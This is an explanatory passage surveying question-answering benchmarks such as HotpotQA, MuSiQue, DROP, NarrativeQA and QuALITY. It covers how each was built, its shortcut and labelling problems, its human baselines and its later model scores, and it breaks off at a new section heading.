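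Chen and Durrett also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, adding nine names drawn at random from the paragraphs to each correct answer. In a partial-input test, a model given only the question and the options scored 68.0%, while the two models also given the paragraphs scored 68.8% and 70.0%, so the paragraphs added almost nothing. Random options are easy to rule out, though, and a careful test-writer would choose better ones.

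### Disconnected reasoning

These studies showed that a model could do well on HotpotQA without joining facts, but not whether ordinary models, which have all ten paragraphs, were joining them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They defined disconnected reasoning as reaching an answer by combining results from separate parts of the text, when no part contains all the supporting facts and nothing learned from one part affects how the model uses another.

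In their illustration, the reader must find which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A sound reader finds the year, 1947, and uses it to pick out India. A disconnected reader looks for a sentence about a country gaining independence in any year, finds only one, and answers "India". It may also find the sentence about the Cold War separately, and so get full marks for supporting facts.

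The test for a question with two supporting facts works like this:

1. Remove the first fact from the paragraphs and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, remove the other one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

If the answer is right, the model could have reached it without having the two facts together. Trivedi and colleagues counted a right answer towards disconnected reasoning only if the model also got the original question right, and they attributed the rest of its score to joining facts.

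On this measure, XLNet, a strong language model of the time, got only 17.5 of its 71.9 F1 points on HotpotQA by joining facts. A much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper got about as many this way, so most of the progress since 2018 had come from better use of shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues checked the test on a model that read one paragraph at a time, and it correctly classed nearly all of that model's score as disconnected reasoning. The test can be unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts and correctly connects it to the other. This is a small worry with XLNet but a larger one with later models that remember much of Wikipedia.

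They also proposed changing existing questions to make them harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. Each question appears three times, once with enough evidence and twice with a supporting fact missing, and the model gets credit only if it identifies all three cases correctly. A disconnected reader tends not to notice that a fact is missing, because it never used that fact. The change lowered the score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8% to 40.7%.

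### Building MuSiQue from single steps

Two years of evidence suggested that asking workers to write multi-hop questions and then checking them was the wrong order. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) started with single-hop questions and combined only those that passed a test for shortcuts.

A short calculation shows why the designers did not simply add more hops. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, working through all *k* of them succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ, which shrinks as *k* grows, while the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* at any length. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, taking every step is more likely to succeed for two hops (0.81) and three (0.73), but the shortcut is better for four (0.66). Longer questions therefore reward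 reasoning only if the designer makes *r* small.

Trivedi and colleagues built the questions in seven steps:

1. They pooled single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. They dropped any that five trained models all got completely wrong, since these were probably errors.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that occurs in another. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and a second question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma.
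3. They hid the name in the second question and gave it to trained models with ten paragraphs. If the models could usually still find the answer, the link was unnecessary and the question went. They also dropped opening questions that models could answer with no paragraphs at all.
4. They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two, three or four hops, some with branches that meet at a later step.
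5. They divided the questions so that no training question shared a component question, an answer to a component or a supporting paragraph with the development or test questions.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from the paragraphs that support other questions in the pool, so nothing about their style would give them away.
7. Workers turned each chain into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and rejected the 8% of chains in which a name meant two different things.

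Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions passed the filter in step 3. The finished set has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. A three-hop example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The reader has to find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

### How wide the gap was, and why

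For the human baseline, Trivedi and colleagues mixed 125 questions each from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and a third multi-hop dataset, and gave them all to the same seven workers, who had passed a qualifying round. Three workers answered each question with access to all its paragraphs, and the most common answer was scored. People scored 78.0% F1 on MuSiQue and 84.5% on HotpotQA, though with only 125 questions from each, a difference of that size could be due to chance. HotpotQA now had three human scores, 91.4% from the question writers, 87.4% from graduate students on bridge questions, and 84.5% from this panel.

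The best model on MuSiQue scored 49.8% on the development questions, 28 points below the workers. Trivedi and colleagues report that the gap was three times as large as on earlier datasets when every model had 20,000 training questions. One of their models, trained on all of HotpotQA, scored 78.4% on that dataset, only six points below the workers. On the third dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, people scored 83.2% and the best model 79.8%, a gap of only 3.4 points. Some of that dataset's questions come from logical rules, such as that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, according to *ConRAG* (2026).

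The stronger evidence that MuSiQue tests joined reasoning comes from models that could not answer the questions in the intended way. A wide gap between models and people would not prove this alone, because unclear questions or bad labels can also lower models' scores. The models below were each trained on 20,000 questions.

| F1 on answers | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, most common of three answers | 84.5% | 78.0% |
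| Model trained to use disconnected reasoning | 68.8% | 37.8% |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8% | 32.0% |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4% | 3.4% |

Trivedi and colleagues also removed some of the seven steps to see what each contributed. Without the filter for unnecessary links, the one-paragraph model rose from 32.0% to 59.2%. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it reached 85.1%, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5%, apparently because the same components appeared in both training and testing. Most multi-hop benchmarks of the time did not control for this repetition.

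MuSiQue reduced the shortcuts without eliminating them. The one-paragraph model still scored 32.0%, nearly two thirds of the best model's score. The best model broke each question into steps and answered them in turn, and its score fell from 57.9% on two hops to 28.1% on four. Another model, which answered in one go, stayed around 42% regardless of the number of hops. The calculation about *r* predicts this flat score for a model taking the shortcut, although other explanations are possible.

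Some of the gold labels may also be wrong, because the workers agreed with each other more than with the labels. When Trivedi and colleagues scored one worker's answer against the other two workers' answers, the result was 84.1%. The workers' most common answer scored 78.0% against the gold label. The two measures differ slightly, since an answer in the first can match either of two others.

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. A model scores only if it correctly judges whether each copy can be answered. On the test questions, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, and the best model's fell from 52.3% to 34.8%.

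### HotpotQA and MuSiQue in 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks, but largely to compare question-answering methods. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the component questions that MuSiQue supplies. It has a model answer them one by one, filling each answer into the next question, and evaluates the model on all 2,417 development questions. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence hop by hop. For MuSiQue, the system reads the number of hops from each question's identifier and rejects any answer that is longer than 15 words or merely repeats an intermediate name. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions.

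Results from set-ups like these are weak evidence about the old gap. *Compositional Self-Improvement* counts exact matches, whereas the workers' 78.0% is F1, and a system that is given the number of hops beforehand has information the workers did not. A score above 78.0% on MuSiQue would show that a system had outperformed the majority vote of a small panel on 125 questions. To show that it had combined the facts, researchers would need to repeat the tests with missing paragraphs.

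### Answers that no passage states

In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, some passage almost always contains the answer, so a model can still copy its final answer from the text. *Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with QUIT, a set of 7,401 questions and 2,405,325 short passages that only hint at the answers. For "Which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles?", a passage might describe a player from Argentina who played for Barcelona and won the World Cup and several Ballon d'Or awards. The reader has to infer that this is Lionel Messi.

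The hints came from two existing collections, one generated by Microsoft's Copilot and the other written by people. Mozafari and colleagues discarded questions with a hint that gave the answer away and kept the five hints per question that best narrowed down the possibilities. For the development and test sets, they used only questions that none of six small language models could answer without a passage. They then made a passage from every combination of one to five hints, in every possible order, which gives 325 passages per question.

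Whether a passage counted as fully relevant also depended on models. Three small models tried to answer the question from it, and the passage qualified if another model judged at least one answer correct. Four people checked the accepted answers for the development and test questions to verify the labels, but the benchmark has no human baseline.

The main results are for systems that first search the passages and then answer from what they find:

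- The best search method put a fully relevant passage first for 12.9% of questions. On ordinary Wikipedia text, where passages state answers openly, the best method managed 60.5%.
- The best complete system, which used Google's Gemma 3 4B to answer, gave an exactly matching answer to 15.3% of questions.
- With perfect search but an automatic ranking of the passages, Gemma 3 4B got about 51%.
- With the best passage for every question, it got 90.2%.

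Most of the loss therefore occurs before the models infer anything from a passage. The 90.2% is generous, however, because Mozafari and colleagues tried every passage for a question and counted the question as answered if any passage led to the right answer. With up to 325 attempts, some successes will be lucky guesses. The three answering models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

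QUIT's questions also differ from the usual inferential questions in needing outside knowledge. The text about Ruth and the ferry contains everything needed to work out that her brother was in Skarvoy. A passage about an unnamed Argentine footballer includes neither Messi's name nor any statement about who has the most titles, so the reader must know enough about football to recognise him. A wrong answer might mean that a model failed to draw an inference or that it lacked this knowledge.

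### Patterns across many comments

Text2DistBench, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), makes lookup useless in a different way. A model reads 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song and answers questions about them as a group, so no single comment contains the answer. The model might have to say what share of viewers are positive, which aspect of a film they discuss most, or which combination of aspect and attitude is second most common.

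The version they tested has 540 questions on ten films and ten songs released between July and October 2025. They chose recent releases to limit contamination, and can generate new versions automatically as more come out. Three language models label each comment by topic and attitude, and the majority label is kept. Software discards comments without a majority or with several topics, then counts the labels to get the gold answers.

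For questions about percentages, the score is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and true shares:

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |predicted share − true share|

If 70% of comments are positive and 30% negative, and a model estimates 60% and 40%, the differences are 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. An answer of 50% each would still score 0.8, so high numbers on this measure are less impressive than they look. The other questions are simply right or wrong. Guo and colleagues reported these averages:

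| Reader | Estimating shares | Most common category | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 86.8% | 80.5% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.1% | 75.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% | 75.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9% | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| Random baseline | 57.7% | 31.4% | 31.5% |

Models did worst on combinations of topic and attitude. GPT-5.1 identified the second most common combination 55.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues also ran a partial-input test, in which they hid the comments and gave the models only background information such as the title, cast and plot. All six models still beat the random baseline, presumably because audiences react to films and songs in fairly predictable ways. Adding the comments raised most scores, so the models were using them.

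Three students labelled all 1,000 comments by hand, and the models' labels matched the students' majority 95% of the time. That is good agreement, but it still leaves two or three disputed labels among each film's 50 comments, enough to swap two topics nearly tied for second place. The students did not answer the benchmark's questions, so there is no human baseline either.

The choice of labellers is a bigger concern. Grok 4 Fast helped set the gold labels and then took the test, and the other two labellers were smaller models from the same families as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top three places on every type of question. They may be the strongest of the six models tested, but a model that interprets an ambiguous comment the way a related labeller does will score higher than an equally careful reader who interprets it differently. Without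 a human score, it is impossible to tell how much this affected the results.

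## DROP: keeping only the questions a model failed

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) appeared years before QUIT and Text2DistBench. Online workers wrote questions about a single paragraph that call for counting, sorting, adding or comparing. Nearly half of the answers must be calculated and can't be copied from the text. A worker could submit a question only if a model running in the background got it wrong. This method, called adversarial collection, affects what a low score on the benchmark means.

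### Questions that need a calculation

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that recount a series of events and contain many numbers. History articles and summaries of American football games worked best, and they added other passages with at least twenty numbers. Workers received five passages at a time and wrote at least twelve questions for five dollars. Each question had to be one that BiDAF, a neural network from 2017, answered incorrectly. BiDAF was no longer among the best models, but Dua and colleagues chose it because it was the easiest to run on a server. The benchmark has 96,567 questions on about 6,700 passages.

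One passage describes a game in which Matt Prater kicks a 43-yard field goal for Denver and John Kasay kicks field goals of 39, 44 and 42 yards for Carolina. The question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" A reader has to:

1. find every field goal in the passage;
2. match each one to its kicker, which gives one for Prater and three for Kasay;
3. compare the totals and answer "John Kasay".

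The passage never gives the totals, and BiDAF answered "Matt Prater".

In a sample of 350 DROP questions, 28.8% needed subtraction, 18.2% a comparison and 16.5% counting. But some were lookup questions that BiDAF happened to get wrong, so a model's failure on a question doesn't prove that the question needs reasoning. For example, one question was what AFR stands for. The passage begins "This Annual Financial Report", but BiDAF gave an answer about an audit firm.

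### The designers' own score

DROP answers can be numbers, dates, or one or more spans from the passage or the question. The benchmark reports exact match and a modified F1. Unlike SQuAD's F1, this one is 0 whenever the predicted and gold numbers differ, so "14 yards" gets no credit if the gold answer is "12 yards". If an answer has several spans, the scoring software pairs each predicted span with a gold span and averages their scores.

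Dua and colleagues report "expert human performance" of 96.4% F1 and 94.1% exact match. The experts were the benchmark's six designers, who together answered 560 of the 9,622 test questions. They wanted to avoid the underestimate that SQuAD's one-worker method gives, but their own method probably overestimates human performance, since they had written the workers' instructions and knew what sort of answer to expect. The paper reports no score for ordinary readers.

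The best existing model, Google's BERT, scored 32.7% F1, almost 64 points below the designers' own score. NAQANet, which Dua and colleagues built for DROP, scored 47.0%. A model given only the question scored 8.6%, and one given only the paragraph scored 2.3%, so the questions were hard to answer without both.

Much of BERT's gap arose because it could answer only by copying a span from the passage. It could find all the right facts and still fail when the answer was a sum or difference that the passage did not contain. On the development set, it scored 70.1% F1 on questions answered by a single span but 14.8% on questions answered by a number, which made up 62% of the set. NAQANet could also count up to nine, and it could add or subtract numbers from the passage by giving each one a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero. It scored 44.2% on the number questions.

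### Writing against stronger models

For *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), workers wrote questions against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. The worker wrote a question about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlighted the answer, and the model won if its answer scored above 40% F1 against the worker's. Workers kept trying until they won. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 winning questions against each model, then gave the development and test questions to three more workers and discarded any that none of them could answer.

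| Model that workers wrote against | Attempts that beat the model | People, F1 | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, F1 | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three new sets, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9% | 43.5% | 65.1% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7% | 26.7% | 52.7% |

Adversarial collection produced more demanding questions. Bartolo and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each set by hand and found that the passage gave the answer almost word for word in 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions written against stronger models more often needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference. People also found them harder, but their score fell by only about five points from the BiDAF set to the RoBERTa set, while the fully trained RoBERTa's fell by 21. The gap between that model and people therefore grew from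 4 points to 21. The size of the gap depends partly on which model the designers choose to have questions written against.

The questions written against BiDAF soon became outdated as a test because RoBERTa nearly matched people on them. This matters for DROP, which also used BiDAF as its adversary. The BiDAF questions were still useful for training. After training on 10,000 of them, RoBERTa scored 39.9% on the hardest set, compared with 41.0% after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself and 22.1% after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions.

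Some questions were hard only because of quirks in one trained copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data from a different random starting point. The new copy's answers exactly matched the reference answers on 19% of the test questions written against the original copy, which had got none of them exactly right.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a useful benchmark. One of their concerns is that it rewards models for being different from the model used to select the questions, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 20 of the missed questions in common. If the designers keep only the 100 questions A missed, they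 discard 80 that B missed, so A scores 0% and B scores 80% even though the two are equally good.

Bowman and Dahl also warned that the filter removes the kinds of questions the opponent model already answers well. If BiDAF can answer most questions about dates, few of them will survive, and the benchmark will not show that a later model is bad at dates. They preferred large, carefully labelled sets of ordinary questions, supplemented occasionally with questions chosen because a model failed them.

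Their main example was Dynabench, a website where people write questions and other test items against current models in successive rounds and other people check them. The *Beat the AI* questions became the first round of its question-answering task. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, do not mention Bowman and Dahl, but they respond to similar objections:

- To avoid tying the questions to one model, they suggest writing against a group of models with different designs.
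- To avoid losing skills that earlier rounds tested, they would evaluate models on all past rounds and on any good fixed test set.
- To keep ordinary cases, they would combine adversarial questions with others, preferably ones that arise naturally.

They acknowledge that they cannot account for whether the questions will be fair to models that do not exist yet ("Obviously, we can't"), but they expect a varied group of good models to be a reasonable approximation. They also defend the focus on failures, arguing that a system people rely on has to handle the worst cases. Their suggestions would meet most of Bowman and Dahl's objection, but only by making adversarial questions one part of a larger test. DROP used a single adversary model and had no such additions.

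In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested whether filtering out the questions a model finds easy puts that model at a disadvantage. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then gave the remaining questions to all 18. Stronger filters generally produced harder tests, but the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model ranked several places lower on the questions it had filtered itself. They found only signs of the same bias in questions that people wrote to fool a live model, including those from *Beat the AI*, because just two of the 18 models had been the ones people were trying to fool.

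In the two datasets that record individual annotators' labels, filtering also favoured questions on which the annotators had disagreed. Wrong gold labels can accumulate in the same way. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950, it fails 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About a third of the questions it fails are then faulty, compared with 5% of the original set. This is why the checks by other workers in *Beat the AI* and Dynabench are important. People can also do the filtering, as in QuALITY, which used readers with a 45-second limit to identify hard questions.

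### DROP since 2019

Researchers first tried to close the gap on DROP with specialised systems. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) describes one with a separate method for predicting each type of answer. Later language models write free text, so they don't need special components to produce a number that is not in the passage. But free text is harder to score, as the company Hugging Face discovered in 2023 when it added DROP to its public ranking of language models. Most models scored below 10% F1, including some that did well on other tests.

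Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces the low scores to the software. The scoring code did not recognise a number followed by a line break, so a correct "10" at the end of a line counted as wrong. The program also stopped each model at its first full stop, which cut "12.25" to "12", and no model got a decimal answer right. Strong models also lost points because they imitated the format of the examples in their instructions. In a discussion thread, Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user reported that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" and then begun a new passage about a basketball team. The program scored all of this text as the answer.

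Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to get correct results. The software closely followed DROP's official scoring code, so the company removed DROP from the ranking until someone wrote a new version. Readers can learn almost nothing from the affected scores about how well those models could read.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 DROP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 41 as ambiguous or badly written and corrected the gold labels of 6 more. These faults accounted for 77% of the models' errors on the original questions. The designers' 94.1% exact match is surprisingly high for a test with so many doubtful items. They may have scored so well because they knew the intended answers.

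On the 209 remaining questions, leading models of January 2025 made very few errors:

| Model | Errors in 209 questions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, high reasoning effort | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | 3 |
| GPT-4o, November version | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 |
| Mistral Small | 25 |

DROP was saturated, since even a perfect model could not have beaten o1 on this set. The scores are not directly comparable with the designers' human score of 96.4%, because people did not answer the cleaned questions. The cleaning also slightly favours models, because Vendrow and colleagues looked for faults only in questions that a model had failed. A bad question stayed in if every model gave the answer marked correct.

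### Language models as writers and judges

*MRCEval* used language models to turn eleven existing datasets, including DROP, into 2,103 multiple-choice questions. For DROP, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three wrong options to go with each gold answer. Three small models then answered the questions, and any question that at least one of them got wrong became a candidate. The researchers automatically filtered the candidates for noise, then drew the final questions at random, including 200 from DROP.

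GPT-4o scored 66.0% on these 200 questions, although it had solved about 98% of the cleaned DROP questions. The multiple-choice format should have made the questions easier, so the selection probably picked out harder ones, and some gold labels or options may be wrong. The instructions also differed, since Vendrow and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, while models in *MRCEval* were told only to read the passage and choose an option. Step-by-step reasoning seems to matter a great deal here. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5%, while a Llama model of the same size that had learned such reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, 86.0%.

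Using models in this way makes a benchmark cheap to build and easy to renew, but it removes the people who would notice a faulty question. In *Beat the AI*, a worker had to write a question that the model got wrong, and other workers had to be able to answer it. *MRCEval* has neither safeguard, and its designers acknowledge that they did not clean the data by hand. If GPT-4o accidentally writes a "wrong" option that is also correct, a small model may choose it, and the question would then be kept. The small models came from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o families, and larger models from all three were later tested on the benchmark, so Bowman and Dahl's concern about shared weaknesses applies here too. The main results include no human baseline, so it is unclear whether o3-mini lost its 14 points through failures of reasoning or on questions that a careful person would also get "wrong".

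## QuALITY: long articles tested on readers with 45 seconds

The questions in SQuAD, HotpotQA and DROP are about texts that take a few minutes to read at most. A benchmark about whole books is harder to build, because someone has to read the books before writing the questions. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) had workers write the questions from plot summaries instead. QuALITY, released four years later, used shorter texts, which its question writers were paid to read in full.

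### NarrativeQA and its summaries

Kočiský and colleagues collected 1,567 stories, half of them books from the free online library Project Gutenberg and half film scripts. The average story has about 60,000 words, and the longest has more than 400,000. They showed workers only a Wikipedia plot summary of about 650 words and asked them to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. The workers wrote 46,765 questions with free-text answers.

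The workers never saw the story itself, so they could not borrow its wording. One question about *Ghostbusters II* asks how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary mentions that Dana has had a son, Oscar, so anyone who has it can look up the answer. In the script, a man makes funny faces at the baby in Dana's buggy and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there." A reader of that scene has to infer that Oscar is her son.

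The summaries also narrowed what workers asked. "What" opens 38.0% of the questions and "who" 23.4%, while "why" opens fewer than 10%. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) attributes the shortage of questions that need an explanation to this method. That is probably right, since a 650-word summary has room for a long story's main characters and events but not for much of what motivates them. Workers could also answer in a word or a short phrase, which suits names better than reasons, and the average answer has fewer than five words.

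Free-text answers are hard to score. Kočiský and colleagues used word-overlap measures from research on translation and summarisation. One, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two answers share in the same order, and calculates precision and recall from its length. For the question about Oscar, the gold answer is "her son". "Dana's baby boy" is correct but shares no words with it, so it scores 0, while the wrong answer "her brother" scores 0.5. NarrativeQA has two gold answers for each question, which makes such cases rarer but doesn't prevent them.

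The human score has the same weakness. Kočiský and colleagues scored one worker's answer against another's, much as in SQuAD, and got 57.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. A program that was given the gold answer and copied the most similar words from the summary scored 59.9, so people probably lost many of their points because of wording. The workers had also read only the summaries, but the paper compares their score with those of models that had to search the full stories. The best of these models scored about 14, and a model that was given only the questions scored 13.2. Nobody measured how well people answer after reading the book or script.

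Recent scores are also hard to interpret. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B scored 35.2 on ROUGE-L when its prompt included the document. Qwen3-8B is one of the small models that beat the workers on RACE. It may have misread the stories, or it may have answered correctly in different words from the reference answers.

### Writers who read the whole article

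Pang and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by using multiple-choice questions. Their 381 texts are each about 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Most are Project Gutenberg stories, largely science fiction, and the rest are nonfiction, mainly from the magazine Slate.

QuALITY used 22 freelance writers, hired after 37 applicants completed a paid trial task. Fifteen of the 22 had degrees in subjects such as English, literature or education, and eleven had taught English or literature at a high school or college. Two writers worked separately on each article, and each read it in full and wrote ten questions with four answer options.

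A writer earned $12.50 per article, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions:

- Most of the people who read the article without a time limit chose the answer the writer had marked as correct.
- Most of them also rated the question as answerable and unambiguous.
- Most of the people who had only 45 seconds got it wrong.

On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus, which brought the writers' pay to about $21 an hour. The writers worked in three rounds. After each one, Pang and colleagues told them how their questions had fared, how much of the article readers had needed to answer them, and which wrong options were the most tempting. The researchers stopped giving work to two writers whose questions weren't good enough.

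The third condition resembles DROP's adversarial collection, but it tests questions on a hurried human reader instead of a model. Pang and colleagues gave two reasons for not using a model. First, models of the time did so badly on long articles that the writers would have learned little from their failures about which questions were hard. Second, Bowman and Dahl had objected to questions selected using a model, and Bowman was also one of QuALITY's designers.

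### Speed validation and the HARD label

Forty-five workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, checked the questions. They had passed a reading test that about 70% of candidates failed. In speed validation, the check with a time limit, each question went through these steps:

1. The worker reads the question and the four options, without the article and with no time limit.
2. The worker presses a button, and the article appears for 40 seconds. That is long enough to skim or search for a keyword, but not to read several thousand words.
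3. The article disappears, and the worker has five more seconds to choose an option. A missing answer counts as wrong.

Five workers answered each question under the 45-second limit, earning 20 cents for each correct answer on top of a flat fee. Pang and colleagues included one easy question in each set of ten to detect careless guessing. Workers got 83.8% of these right, so most were making a real effort.

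In untimed validation, workers spent nearly an hour on each article, reading all of it, answering its twenty questions, and judging whether each question was clear. Three workers did this for each training question and five for each development and test question. The gold label is the most common choice among these workers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped every question that had no majority answer or that most workers thought ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

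A question is HARD if most of the five timed workers got it wrong, and EASY otherwise. The HARD set has 3,360 questions, 49.9% of the total. One of them asks how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement, and the right option is that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it. Searching for "Chevrolet" should find the advertisement quickly, but the reader also has to know how she first reacted and that she later regretted it.

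The label also depends on which workers were searching and when. The timed workers answered 39.5% of the writers' questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. A question labeled HARD in the first round might have been labeled EASY in the last. Luck also affects the label, since five workers guessing at random would produce a correct majority about one time in ten.

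### What the questions ask

Both teams sorted a sample of their questions by what the reader has to work out, using similar categories.

| The question is about | NarrativeQA, 300 questions | QuALITY, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 30.5% | 5.6% |
| A description | 24.5% | 33.2% |
| A location | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| A reason | 9.4% | 31.2% |
| A method | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Interpretation or symbolism | no such category | 27.8% |

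The percentages are approximate because a QuALITY question can belong to several categories and Pang and colleagues sorted the questions without reading the full articles. The differences from NarrativeQA are still too large to be an effect of the sorting. Questions about reasons are about three times as common in QuALITY as in NarrativeQA, and questions about people are far less common. "What" is the most common opening word in both benchmarks, but in QuALITY, "what" questions usually ask for a description or an interpretation.

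The wording of the options also reveals little about which one is correct. Pang and colleagues tried a rule that picks the option with the largest share of its words in the article, and it got 26.6% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A simple word-matching rule had scored 32.2% on RACE.

### A panel of three readers

For the human baseline, Pang and colleagues drew 20 articles at random, with 367 questions in total. Three workers who had not seen the article answered each question, and their majority answer was scored against the gold label.

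| Reader | All questions | HARD | EASY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers, majority answer | 93.5% | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Best model in the 2021 paper | 55.4% | 46.7% | not reported |

Both model scores come from DeBERTaV3-large, with two different ways of choosing excerpts from the article. The gap between people and the model was 38.1 points on all questions and 42.4 on HARD ones.

The 93.5% is a panel's score, and a single reader would probably do slightly worse. In the main collection, individual workers chose the gold label 91.2% of the time, even though their own votes had helped to set it. The HARD score is less certain than the overall one because, judging by the three percentages, only about 160 of the 367 questions were HARD, so a few answers either way would change it noticeably.

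Before measuring the human baseline, Pang and colleagues also removed the 883 questions on which people disagreed, 11.6% of those the writers produced. This was sensible, because a question without a clear answer cannot test anyone, and removing them helps models as well as people. But the 93.5% baseline measures how often careful readers agree with each other on questions selected for agreement, not how much a person understands of a typical article.

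Even without a time limit, people scored eight points lower on HARD questions than on EASY ones, so some HARD questions must be difficult for reasons other than the time needed to find the evidence. A few may be faulty, since selecting questions that hurried workers fail can also select ones with wrong gold labels, as selecting a model's failures does. Workers rated HARD questions clear and answerable 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for EASY ones.

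### Whether HARD questions need the whole article

Pang and colleagues designed speed validation to find questions that require an understanding of the wider text. A wrong answer after 45 seconds shows only that the worker did not find the evidence in time. The evidence could be spread across the article or confined to one paragraph in the middle that contains none of the question's words.

They had a way to check this. During untimed validation, workers also estimated how much of the article each question required.

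| Context needed | HARD | EASY |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| A long paragraph or two | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| At least a third of the article | 26.1% | 21.7% |

In about a quarter of the ratings for HARD questions, raters judged that answering required a third of the article or more, and the figure for EASY questions was less than five percentage points lower. By these estimates, nearly three quarters of HARD questions need no more than a long paragraph or two, which is still much more context than the typical SQuAD question needs.

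The workers' estimates of how much context each question needs are unreliable. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The median was 0.71 for the answers but only 0.12 for the amount of context needed. Workers may have interpreted "needed" differently, since someone who has just read a whole story can't easily tell which parts contributed to an answer. The ratings therefore can't establish how many questions depend on the full article, and they are weak evidence that the HARD ones do.

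An experiment with excerpts is also inconclusive. Most of the models that Pang and colleagues tested could read only a few hundred words, so software chose the sentences most similar to the question, up to 300 words. To see how much a better search would help, the researchers had it look for sentences similar to the correct answer instead. One model's score on the development questions rose from 40.0% to 78.3%, still 15 points below the human score. Pang and colleagues concluded that QuALITY questions "require reasoning over the full passage".

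The remaining 15 points could just as well come from the models' weakness. The 78.3% may also be too high, because choosing an excerpt for its similarity to the right option makes that option easier to recognise. The model did almost as well on HARD questions (77.7%), which fits this explanation. Models trained only on RACE, which had no chance to learn this pattern, reached at most 59.8% with the same kind of help. Pang and colleagues warned that these scores have very limited value for comparisons.

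### Answering without the article

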